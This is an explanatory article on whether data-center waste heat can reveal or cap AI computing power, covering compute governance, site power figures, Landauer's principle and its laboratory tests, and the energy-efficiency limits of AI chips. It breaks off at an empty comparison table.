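# Waste heat as a measure of computing power, and whether thermodynamic limits can constrain advanced AI

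## What does a computer's heat have to do with governing AI?

Waste heat is the heat a computer gives off as it runs. A computer running steadily turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat, so a data center (a building or campus full of computers) that draws 100 megawatts of electricity gives off close to 100 megawatts of heat. Engineers have long treated this heat as a nuisance, and it now also comes up in debates about governing artificial intelligence (AI), because the largest AI data centers draw as much power as cities and their cooling equipment is big enough to see in satellite photographs. Some people hope outsiders could use this heat to estimate how much computing a site does. Some also hope that a limit on power, whether set by a government or by physics, could hold back advanced AI.

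### Why governance proposals act on computing power

AI systems are built with data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Only computing power depends on scarce physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating it on that difference. Anyone who has downloaded a published algorithm can copy it for free, so taking the original offline changes little. A chip, however, can do only a limited amount of computation at a time. Its owner can cut off a user, and an inspector can count the chips in a room and look up their speed. Chip production also depends on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

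This could help a regulator because a frontier model needs a great many chips. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 arithmetic operations, which companies spread over hundreds of thousands of chips to finish in reasonable time. The number of operations has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers pay for this growth because a model's errors fall fairly smoothly as training computing rises, a regularity known as scaling laws.

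The same regularity makes the amount of computing used to train a model a rough measure of its capability, and policymakers have used it as one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, recommends using such a threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, because the amount of computing does not track every risk and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given capability.

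International proposals also rely on hardware. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would use satellites to look for hidden data centers and five would monitor power consumption. Both methods depend on the fact that a big computing site must take in power and get rid of heat. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not show what runs inside it.

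### The units

A joule is a unit of energy, roughly the amount needed to lift an apple one meter. A watt is one joule per second, so watts measure how fast energy flows. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill, is 3.6 million joules.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Computing work is measured in total FLOP, and computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, so a figure in FLOP/s means little without the number format. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts each site's computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. One H100 counts as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, which is the peak rate on the data sheet. Real workloads run below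 that rate.

IT power is the power that computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power of the whole facility divided by its IT power, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. According to a US government-commissioned energy report cited by Epoch AI, specialized AI data centers in the United States had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all US data centers.

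### Where 100 megawatts go

By the first law of thermodynamics, energy neither appears nor vanishes; it only changes form. For any building this gives a simple balance:

electric power in = heat out + other energy out + growth of the energy stored inside

Stored energy changes while a site warms up, cools down or charges its batteries, but these changes roughly cancel over a day of steady running. The "other energy" is tiny for a computer. An aluminum smelter stores part of its electricity in the metal, whereas a processor pushes electric charge back and forth through resistance, and the new pattern of bits it produces holds practically none of the energy used. A little energy also leaves as light through optical fibers. Astrid Wynne of the company TechBuyer, quoted in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, puts the share that does not become heat at under 0.1 percent. Erasing one bit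 has a theoretical minimum heat, the Landauer limit, but the energy balance holds however far above that minimum the chips run.

Epoch AI has calculated how a site full of Nvidia's GB200 servers uses power at full load. Of every 100 MW, the AI chips use about 41 MW. The other processors, storage and links in the same servers use 22 MW, and the switches and management computers outside the servers use another 9 MW. The remaining 29 MW (the figures are rounded) goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

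The power enters through a substation and passes through transformers and battery-backed supplies that protect the servers against outages. Each stage turns some of it into heat, though the best equipment loses little. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, assume a loss of 1 percent in the battery-backed supply and half a percent in distribution. The chips then release heat in a very small space. A current Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove that much heat fast enough, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, leaves the rack and passes its heat to a loop of water, which carries it toward the outside.

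Many sites remove the heat with a chiller, which is a large refrigerator, and a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away as vapor. Others use air-cooled chillers, where fans pull outside air over the refrigerator's coils. The electricity that drives the compressors and fans also turns into heat, so the 29 MW of overhead end up in the surroundings along with the 71 MW from the computers. Zhang and colleagues calculate that evaporative systems use between 0.38 and 2.63 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, depending on climate and coolant temperature. For 71 MW of computers, that is about 27,000 to 190,000 liters an hour.

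Selling the heat does not change the balance. The Finnish supercomputer LUMI feeds its heat into Kajaani's district heating network (*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*, 2026), where it warms houses instead of the air above a cooling tower.

The overhead matters to anyone estimating computing power from heat. Epoch's example assumes a PUE of 1.4, while Zhang and colleagues find that a well-designed liquid-cooled site could get down to 1.07 or 1.08 with the chillers off all year. If both sites gave off 100 MW of heat, the liquid-cooled one could run about 93 MW of computers and Epoch's could run 71 MW. An observer who knew nothing about the cooling could therefore be wrong about the IT power by up to 30 percent, before considering what the computers were doing.

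### From watts to capability

Two multiplications connect the heat of a site to what its owner can do with AI:

power × energy efficiency × time = operations

operations × algorithmic efficiency = effective computing

Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per joule. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computing a method needs to reach a fixed level of AI performance. A developer whose method is twice as efficient as a competitor's can achieve with 10^26 operations what the competitor achieves with 2 × 10^26.

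Estimates of power and computing capacity at the largest site that Epoch AI tracks work out to about 2.3 × 10^12 8-bit FLOP per joule of IT energy at peak speed. With the same equipment, the 71 MW of computers in the 100 MW example would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s and take about a week to complete 10^26 operations. A real training run never holds the peak rate, so it would take longer, perhaps three weeks if the chips averaged a third of that rate.

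Heat measures only the power in this chain. An observer can bring a clock and keep watching, which supplies the time. The energy efficiency has to come from knowledge of the chips and how the operator runs them, and the algorithmic efficiency from knowledge of the software, which gives off no heat of its own. How much this matters is easy to see in Epoch AI's estimates for the five sites with the most IT power in late 2026:

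| Site (owner) | IT power, MW | Thousand H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475 | 1,184 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818 | 789 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019 | 1,237 |
| Meta Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770 | 1,139 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, while SpaceXAI, Meta and Microsoft mainly buy Nvidia's. New Carlisle would rank second among these sites by heat but third by computing capacity. The figures in the last column are somewhat uncertain, because Epoch AI often has to infer which chips a site uses from what its owner has been buying. Epoch AI also gives its power estimates only an 80 percent chance of being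 within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

### How large the sites are and how fast they grow

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, could in principle perform 10^26 8-bit operations in under ten hours. It has 1,246 MW of IT power capacity, while the whole city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The 99 sites in the Epoch AI database have a total IT capacity of 15.7 GW, or 20.4 GW with overhead. On average, such sites draw only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, and the heat they produce depends on the power they actually draw.

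The IT power of whichever site is largest at the time has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A separate Epoch AI analysis of the record holders since August 2024 found that their computing capacity has doubled every seven months. By 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW, and Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents.

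Power at the record sites has been doubling every ten months, or growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, while their computing has been doubling every seven months, or growing by a factor of 3.3. So their computing per watt has been rising by about 43 percent a year, close to the 40 percent a year that Epoch AI gives for the energy efficiency of AI hardware in general. At that rate, a megawatt of heat from a new site represents about twice as much computing as a megawatt did two years earlier.

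### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The verification claim is that an outsider can work out how much computing a site does by measuring its heat. The constraint claim is that limiting heat or power can limit what AI is able to do. People probably conflate the two because both start from the energy balance, but the first depends on how heat relates to computing, and the second on how heat or power relates to AI's abilities.

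For verification to work, the outsider must be able to find the heat and measure it precisely enough, and the operator must be unable to hide it or pass it off as something innocent. The energy used per operation must also fall within a known and fairly narrow range. That last condition is doubtful. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly constrain the amount of computing, because the operator controls much of what determines how much energy an operation uses.

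A more modest form of verification would set only an upper limit on a site's computing, which may be all that inspectors need for a treaty that forbids large training runs. They could calculate that limit from the site's heat if they knew the most efficient chip the operator could have. At the efficiency of the Abilene site, for example, 1 MW of IT power would take about 470 days at peak speed to perform 10^26 8-bit operations. Inspectors could not calculate a minimum from the heat, because electric heaters could produce the same amount.

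The constraint claim does not depend on thermal cameras, because a government could enforce a cap through utility meters and building permits. It does depend on energy efficiency and algorithmic efficiency reaching limits, or at least improving slowly over the time the cap is meant to last. The most sweeping version of the claim comes from Zhu and Zhu (2026), who argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that, if computing keeps growing exponentially, thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity for heat will be the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades. They describe waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation, but the ratio has been changing by some 40 percent a year, so a fixed amount of heat does not correspond to a fixed amount of computing. The planetary limit is also a long way off. AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end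 of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is roughly a four-millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

Either claim could hold without the other. If chips became twice as efficient every year and their makers published the exact figures, inspectors could still convert heat into operations, but the amount of computing possible under a fixed power cap would double annually. If chips and algorithms stopped improving, a cap would permanently limit what could be done at every site whose meter the authorities could read, but a data center in a disused mine with its own generators could go on computing unnoticed.

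## What is the least heat a computation must give off?

A cap on power would permanently limit computing if physics fixed the number of operations possible per joule. The closest thing to such a rule is Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed in 1961. Under this principle, erasing one bit of information gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The principle sets a minimum for erasing information, not for computing as such, so the least heat a computation must give off under it depends on how much the computation has to erase.

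### One bit in two wells

A tiny bead in water can store one bit if it can rest in either of two hollows with a ridge between them, an arrangement physicists call a double well. The bead stands for 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. Water molecules keep knocking the bead about, but the ridge is high enough that they hardly ever knock it across.

Erasing the bit means getting the bead into the left well wherever it started, by the same procedure in both cases. (An operator who looked first could leave the bead alone whenever it was already on the left, but would then hold a record of where it had been, and would have to erase that.)

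A system that is equally likely to be in any of W states has an entropy of k ln W. Before the erasure the bead may be on either side, so W is 2 and the entropy of the bit is k ln 2. Afterwards only one possibility remains, and k ln 1 is zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total entropy of the bit and its surroundings fall, at least on average, so the water has to gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into water at temperature T raises the water's entropy by Q/T. Therefore

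Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or Q ≥ kT ln 2

The deeper reason is that the laws of motion, at the level of single molecules, never lead from two different states to the same one. If the bead ends up on the left whichever side it started on, the difference between the two starting positions must remain in slightly different motions of the water molecules, where nobody can recover it.

A simple imaginary machine reaches this minimum exactly. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard described a cylinder that holds a single gas molecule, with a partition in the middle. Whether the molecule is on the left or the right stores one bit. To erase the bit, an operator pulls out the partition and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. A one-molecule gas in volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so the total work of halving the volume is kT ln 2. Since the gas is no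 warmer at the end, all of that work has left as heat.

At 300 K, or 27 °C, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) express this limit as at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule. A megawatt therefore allows at most 3.5 × 10^26 erasures a second. Running the computer colder lowers the limit at the chip, to 3.8 × 10^-23 joules at 4 K, but a refrigerator then has to move that heat to the warmer outside air. Even a perfect refrigerator adds enough heat of its own to bring the total back to kT ln 2 at the outside temperature, so a data center on Earth can't get below the limit by cooling its chips.

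### Erasing and computing

An operation is logically irreversible if its inputs cannot be worked out from its result. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* gives the example of addition, where a 4 may have come from 2 + 2 or 1 + 3. The AND gate, one of the building blocks of a chip, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 in the three other cases. With random inputs, two bits go in and only about 0.81 bits come out, so a gate that discards its inputs must give off at least 1.19 times kT ln 2 of heat on average. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information, so it has no minimum.

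A process is thermodynamically irreversible if it raises the total entropy of the system and its surroundings. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2011) shows that a logically irreversible operation may or may not be thermodynamically irreversible. Suppose a machine slowly erases a random bit. This moves k ln 2 of entropy from the bit into the surroundings and leaves the total unchanged. Run backwards, the machine would take heat from the surroundings, turn it into work and make the bit random again. Now suppose the program and its input already determine the bit's value, as they do for nearly everything a computer stores along the way. The bit then has no entropy to lose, but erasing it still gives off kT ln 2 of heat because the procedure has to work for either value, so the total entropy rises.

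Bennett calls this wasteful. In 1973 he showed how to avoid it by rewriting any computation as a series of steps that each preserve their input. Landauer's principle sets no minimum heat for such steps.

It is easy to underestimate this heat by ignoring the blank memory a computation uses up. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that a machine can copy any number of unknown bits into a register of zeros with as little heat as one likes, if it works slowly enough. But the blank register is a resource, like a charged battery. A machine with a finite memory that keeps taking in new data must eventually clear some of that memory. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore apply the limit only to machines that return to their starting state, and they count the preparation of the memory as part of the process.

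### Tests in the laboratory

For about fifty years nobody could test the principle, because 3 × 10^-21 joules is far too little heat for a thermometer to measure. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, credit two advances with making tests possible. Researchers found a way to calculate the heat from a particle's path and the known forces on it, and they developed traps that hold a small particle in wells of the experimenter's choosing.

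Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon ran the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in detail. The team put a glass bead two micrometers across in water and switched a laser beam between two spots about a micrometer apart, 10,000 times a second, which created two stable energy wells for the bead. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser over one second, lowering the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the water cell so that the flow pushed the bead toward the 0 side with increasing force, stopped the flow and turned the laser back up. They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting.

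The average heat fell as the dragging stage lengthened from 5 to 40 seconds. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, compared with a predicted 0.69 kT. The limit applies only to the average, and in some single runs the heat was below it or even negative, because molecular collisions happened to carry the bead across.

In that experiment, the bead ended up in the wrong well at least one time in twenty, the team averaged only over the runs that worked, and they used a simulation to estimate the heat from raising and lowering the ridge. Jun and colleagues avoided these problems by not using physical wells. A camera photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometers across every 10 milliseconds, a computer calculated the force a double well would exert at the particle's position, and electrodes applied that force. This let them make the ridge 13 kT high, so the particle practically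 never crossed by accident and every erasure was complete. Their result for infinitely slow erasure was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

Jun and colleagues also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the ridge as before but left out the tilt that pushes the particle to one side. The particle ended up left or right at random, so there were two possibilities before and two after. This time the heat came to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Handling a bit seems to give off almost no heat unless it forces two possibilities into one.

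Other groups have since worked with other systems, including superconducting circuits. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test on a single atom that agreed with the principle. It also describes an experiment in which researchers moved charge through a resistor without erasing known information and lost much less energy than kT ln 2. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports an experiment with two unequal wells in which erasure took less work than kT ln 2. This does not violate the principle, because a bead that ends up in the roomier well has more possible positions, and this gain in entropy makes up for part of the entropy lost in erasure. Returning the bead to its original condition would take additional work equal to the difference.

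### What speed costs

Both figures near 0.7 kT are extrapolations, because any erasure that takes a finite time gives off more heat. With the limit for very slow erasures fixed at kT ln 2, the Lyon data fit a heat of 0.69 kT plus 8.15 kT divided by the duration in seconds, so a five-second erasure gives off about 2.3 kT. The extra heat comes from friction. Dragging a bead the same distance twice as fast takes twice the force, so it gives off twice the heat.

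Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out how small the extra heat could get if an experimenter could reshape the wells at will from moment to moment. They proved that the least average work W for a complete erasure in time τ satisfies

ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2 Var(x)/(Dτ)

D is the diffusion coefficient, a measure of how quickly the bead wanders through the fluid. Var(x) is the variance of its starting position, roughly the square of half the distance between the wells. Both bounds on the extra work fall as 1/τ. They differ by a factor of four because a very fast erasure only has to push the bead just past the midpoint, half the distance to the bottom of the other well, and for a given duration the friction heat is proportional to the square of the distance. Proesmans and colleagues put the extra heat in the real experiments at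 3.1 times the optimum for Jun's trap and 5.7 times for the Lyon one.

The formula gives huge numbers for beads in water. Jun's bead had a D of 1.7 square micrometers per second and wells five micrometers apart, so erasing its bit in a microsecond would take at least 1.8 million kT. The minimum for a transistor is far lower, because its charge carriers are much more mobile and move much shorter distances, and the formula depends on the square of the distance.

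The 1/τ rule may not hold for the memory on a chip. Basile and Proesmans (2024), in *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory*, simulated the six-transistor cell that stores one bit in a processor's fast memory. The cell draws current all the time to hold its bit, so a slower erasure gives off more heat. In their model, the heat fell steadily toward about 4.7 kT as the erasure got faster, at an error rate of 0.5 percent, and a tenfold gain in speed needed only about 0.07 volts more on a control line. The model leaves out the flaws of real transistors. Still, Basile and Proesmans conclude that no fundamental physical reason stops the efficiency of computing from improving exponentially for several more decades. If they are right, physics is unlikely to impose a power cap soon.

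An erasure probably has a minimum duration. *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* (Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet, 2022) studies a bit stored in a single quantum level, and its results suggest that this minimum is ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At 300 K that is about 25 femtoseconds, thousands of times shorter than a chip's clock cycle.

### What reliability costs

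A memory also needs a high ridge to keep its bit. The average time before a bead hops across by itself grows exponentially with the height of the ridge. In the Lyon trap, it is about 10 seconds at 2.2 kT and about 3,000 seconds at 8 kT. Bérut and colleagues cite simulations in which their procedure succeeds about 94 percent of the time with a ridge of 8 kT and 99 percent with one of 15 kT.

A high ridge need not produce much heat. Jun's control experiment lowered and raised a ridge of 13 kT and gave off almost no heat, because a slow enough procedure recovers the energy. A circuit that doesn't recover it gives off the ridge's full energy as heat each time it switches. Basile and Proesmans find a similar trade-off in their memory cell, where a lower supply voltage cuts the heat by orders of magnitude but exponentially shortens the time the cell can hold its bit.

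John Norton, in *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation*, argues that making sure a process finishes uses up additional free energy (the energy available for work). On the scale of molecules, anything that runs forward can also run backward by chance. To make the finished state r times as likely as the starting state, free energy has to fall by kT ln r. Odds of 20 to 1 require a drop of 3 kT, and a drop of 25 kT gives odds of about 7 × 10^10 to 1. By the same formula, odds of 10^26 to 1, enough for roughly one failure in all the operations of a frontier training run, would require a drop of 60 kT. That is less than a hundred times the Landauer limit, because the required drop grows only with the logarithm of the odds.

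### Norton's objections and the replies

Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has a bigger complaint, that nobody has properly proved Landauer's principle. *Waiting for Landauer* (Norton, 2011) goes through the usual derivations. He says Szilard's cylinder shows only that one erasure procedure gives off kT ln 2 of heat, and that the waste comes from its ill-advised first step, removing the partition. He also rejects the counting of states that gives a stored bit an entropy of k ln 2. The molecule is always in one half of the cylinder, he argues, even if an outsider doesn't know which. Erasure then moves it from one half to another of the same size, so the volume available to it doesn't have to shrink.

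In 2007 James Ladyman and colleagues tried a different kind of proof. They connected an eraser of any design to a one-molecule engine that turns heat into work, and showed that an eraser below the limit would let the pair break the second law. Norton replies that they assume the second law from the start, so the proof can't explain why the law holds. He adds that the idealized steps they allow, such as expanding a one-molecule gas without loss, could be combined into a machine that breaks the law anyway. In *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* he extends his criticism to every reversible process on the molecular scale. If a process is in perfect balance at each stage, it is as likely to move backward as forward, so it never reliably finishes.

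Bennett partly accepts the charge of circularity, agreeing that the principle is in a sense a consequence or restatement of the second law, but he defends it as a useful one. This concession hardly matters for limits on computers, since nobody expects a data center to break the second law. In a reply to another critic, the philosopher Orly Shenker, Bennett also answers the claim that erasure merely moves things about. A mechanism that can merge two paths must at some instant open the barrier between them. The moving part then suddenly has twice as much room and does no work in exchange, so the entropy rises by k ln 2 whichever path it was on.

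Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, offers a proof that derives a statistical version of the second law instead of assuming it. He doesn't neglect fluctuations or suppose that reversible processes exist. He does suppose that the surroundings start out in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the memory. If erasing a 0 dissipates an entropy of a and erasing a 1 dissipates b, his result for one bit is

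e^(-a/k) + e^(-b/k) ≤ 1

An engineer can make either a or b small. But if a, the value for erasing a 0, is only 0.1k, then b, the value for erasing a 1, is at least 2.35k, and the average of the two can't be less than k ln 2. On fluctuations, Myrvold replies that the heat in a single run may be almost anything, but that the average comes as close as one likes to the reversible value if the process is run slowly enough.

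The disagreement seems to be about which sources of heat to count. Myrvold assumes an outside agent controls the process and leaves out the heat the agent gives off, just as the experimenters left out the heat from their cameras and computers. Norton includes the machinery that drives the process, which also has to move forward reliably. The few extra kT he adds would matter a lot if every bit needed its own molecular motor. But in a chip, one clock signal drives a great many bits, and about 25 kT would move such a shared driver forward almost without fail, so the extra heat per bit could be tiny.

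Norton has also moved closer to the common figure. *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton, 2025) separates strong erasure, which leaves no trace of the old value anywhere, from weak erasure, which may leave one in the surroundings. He finds no minimum for weak erasure. His example is to turn Szilard's cylinder on its end, so that the molecule's horizontal position no longer depends on the old value but its height still does. This moves the information without getting rid of it, and Norton knows of no procedure whose only trace is a slight difference in the heat given off. For strong erasure of a bit with two equal states, he derives a minimum of kT ln 2 and adds that fluctuations raise the actual heat above it. He has no eraser that gives off less than this minimum, though he still rejects the standard proofs and doubts that any machine could get close to it.

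### Whole computations

A program does more than erase single random bits. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute and colleagues have studied the cost of larger computations with stochastic thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work in small systems that fluctuate. One of their results concerns the fit between a device and its data. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2017), in *Dependence of Dissipation on the Initial Distribution over States*, consider a device that wastes least when its inputs have the probabilities q, and feed it inputs with the probabilities p. The extra entropy it creates is

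k [D(p‖q) − D(p′‖q′)]

where p′ and q′ are the corresponding probabilities of the outputs, and D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Take an ideal eraser tuned to data that are 99 percent zeros. Given random bits, it gives off 2.3 kT per bit on average, more than three times the Landauer limit. Running it more slowly does not help, because the waste comes from the mismatch.

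The minimum heat also depends on how a circuit is wired. Suppose a computer holds two copies of the same random bit. If two separate parts erase one copy each, they give off at least 2 kT ln 2 in total, since neither can use the other copy. A circuit that first uses one copy to clear the other, which is a logically reversible step, and then erases the remaining copy can give off as little as kT ln 2. Wolpert and Kolchinsky (2020) analyze such losses in *Thermodynamics of Computing with Circuits* and find that two circuits that compute the same function can have different minimum heat outputs. Even with perfect hardware, then, no single ratio would convert heat into a count of operations.

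### Limits on speed

People sometimes quote physical limits on the speed of computation instead, which involve much larger numbers. Margolus and Levitin (1998) proved in *The Maximum Speed of Dynamical Evolution* that a quantum system with an average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least h/(4E) of time to change into a state fully distinguishable from its starting one, where h is Planck's constant. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10^33 such changes a second. In 1962, the biophysicist Hans Bremermann had reached a similar limit of roughly 10^50 bits a second per kilogram of matter.

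These limits concern the energy a machine contains, not the energy it gives off as heat. Similarly, a pendulum's energy determines how fast the weight moves, but swinging doesn't use that energy up, and only friction turns it into heat. The same joule could in principle drive 6 × 10^33 changes in one second and as many again in the next. The Margolus-Levitin bound therefore doesn't provide the limit on operations per joule of electricity that a power cap would need.

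The bound is also too high to matter in practice. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), applied it to a one-kilogram computer that uses its entire mass as energy (E = mc²) and got 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. An Nvidia H100, on a board of very roughly that weight, performs about 2 × 10^15. Even a switch that contained only kT ln 2 of energy at room temperature could flip 17 trillion times a second, thousands of times the clock rate of today's chips. Heat would limit Lloyd's computer long before the bound did. The computer would be a ball of plasma at several hundred million degrees, and to clear its errors as fast as its surface allowed, it would have to radiate about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

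## How far above that minimum do today's AI chips run?

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, gives off about 240 million times the Landauer limit in heat per operation. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts, and it performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second on ordinary ("dense") data. Nvidia lists a rate of 1,979 trillion, which assumes the chip can skip half the arithmetic because half the numbers are zeros. Dividing 700 watts by the dense rate gives 0.71 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, while erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

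*Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports an even larger ratio, 10^19 to 10^20, by comparing the limit with the energy a language model uses to produce one token (a word or piece of a word). But a token takes about 10^12 operations, and each operation takes a great deal of switching, so neither ratio is a good measure of how much engineers could still improve efficiency.

### What one operation involves

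A chip stores a bit as electric charge on the gate of a transistor (a microscopic switch) and on the wires leading to it. To change a 1 into a 0, the chip drains the charge to ground, and its stored energy turns into heat.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many transistors switch in each operation. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, which comes to about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of the chip serves such arithmetic. In a typical chip about a tenth of the transistors switch in any one cycle, so one operation switches between 5,000 and 15,000. Each switch, including its share of the heat from the rest of the chip, therefore gives off 17,000 to 50,000 times the Landauer limit, which is still a lot but far less than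 240 million times.

Moving data often takes more energy than the arithmetic. According to figures Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across the chip uses 0.6, and reading one bit from main memory uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, over a hundred times the H100's total per operation. That total can be so low only because AI workloads use each number many times. At full speed, the chip performs about 590 operations for every 16-bit number its memory can deliver.

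### A ceiling for ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues studied how efficient such chips could ever become. They considered CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), the technology used in practically all commercial processors, and estimated the least heat it could produce from switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. They assumed 4-bit numbers and a chip near room temperature.

The heat from switching in each operation is the energy per switch times the number of switches. A transistor has to hold its bit against thermal noise, so Ho and colleagues allow 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, a range that covers earlier estimates. (They give kT ln 2 at 300 K as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is the value of kT, but their range doesn't depend on it.) They estimate the number of switches from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier with roughly 300 transistors, about 30 of which would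 switch each time. A real chip also needs control circuits, so they allow anything from 30 to 3,000 switches. If switching were the only source of heat, these ranges would permit between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule.

The heat from the wires is

capacitance per meter × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

Capacitance is the charge a wire stores per volt. Per meter of wire, it hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, though Ho and colleagues optimistically allow for a tenfold reduction. They estimate the wire length per transistor at about 240 nanometers in an H100 and between 12.5 and 190 nanometers in a future chip. They assume each switch charges at least one wire.

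Voltage matters most because the formula squares it. Lowering it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1, the lowest value in the estimated range, would cut the heat from the wires by a factor of 49. The theoretical minimum is 36 millivolts, but at that voltage a transistor would pass only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. Together, these ranges give between about 2 × 10^13 and 10^19 operations per joule.

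Leakage is the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. Eighty billion of the older flat transistors could lose 520 watts to leakage. The same number of the fin-shaped transistors that spread in the 2010s would lose about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of the total.

They then drew random values from all the ranges many times. The results center on 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.2 femtojoules each (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). Even at this ceiling, each operation uses about 74,000 times the Landauer limit. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so for comparison they divided the operations per joule by 16, assuming that a multiplier's energy grows with the square of the number of digits. That gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves.

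The estimate is rough. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Ho and colleagues also consider only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leave out memory access, so a real chip would probably stop some way below their ceiling.

However, the ceiling applies only to digital chips that work with electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. It doesn't cover analog chips, optical chips, or reversible designs, which would recover most of that energy through adiabatic switching.

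### The chips of 2025 and 2026

Most of the newest large sites use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose successor, Rubin, went into full production in 2026. For AI training, Nvidia rates Blackwell at 10 × 10^15 4-bit operations a second and Rubin at 35 × 10^15. MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026) lists their rated power as 1,200 and 2,300 watts, which works out to 8.3 × 10^12 and 15 × 10^12 operations per joule.

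Comparisons between generations depend heavily on the number format. The table gives peak rates on dense data, in trillions of floating-point operations per joule of chip energy. The 8-bit and 16-bit rates for Rubin come from a preliminary Nvidia data sheet. The ceilings use Ho and colleagues' rule for converting between formats.

| | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
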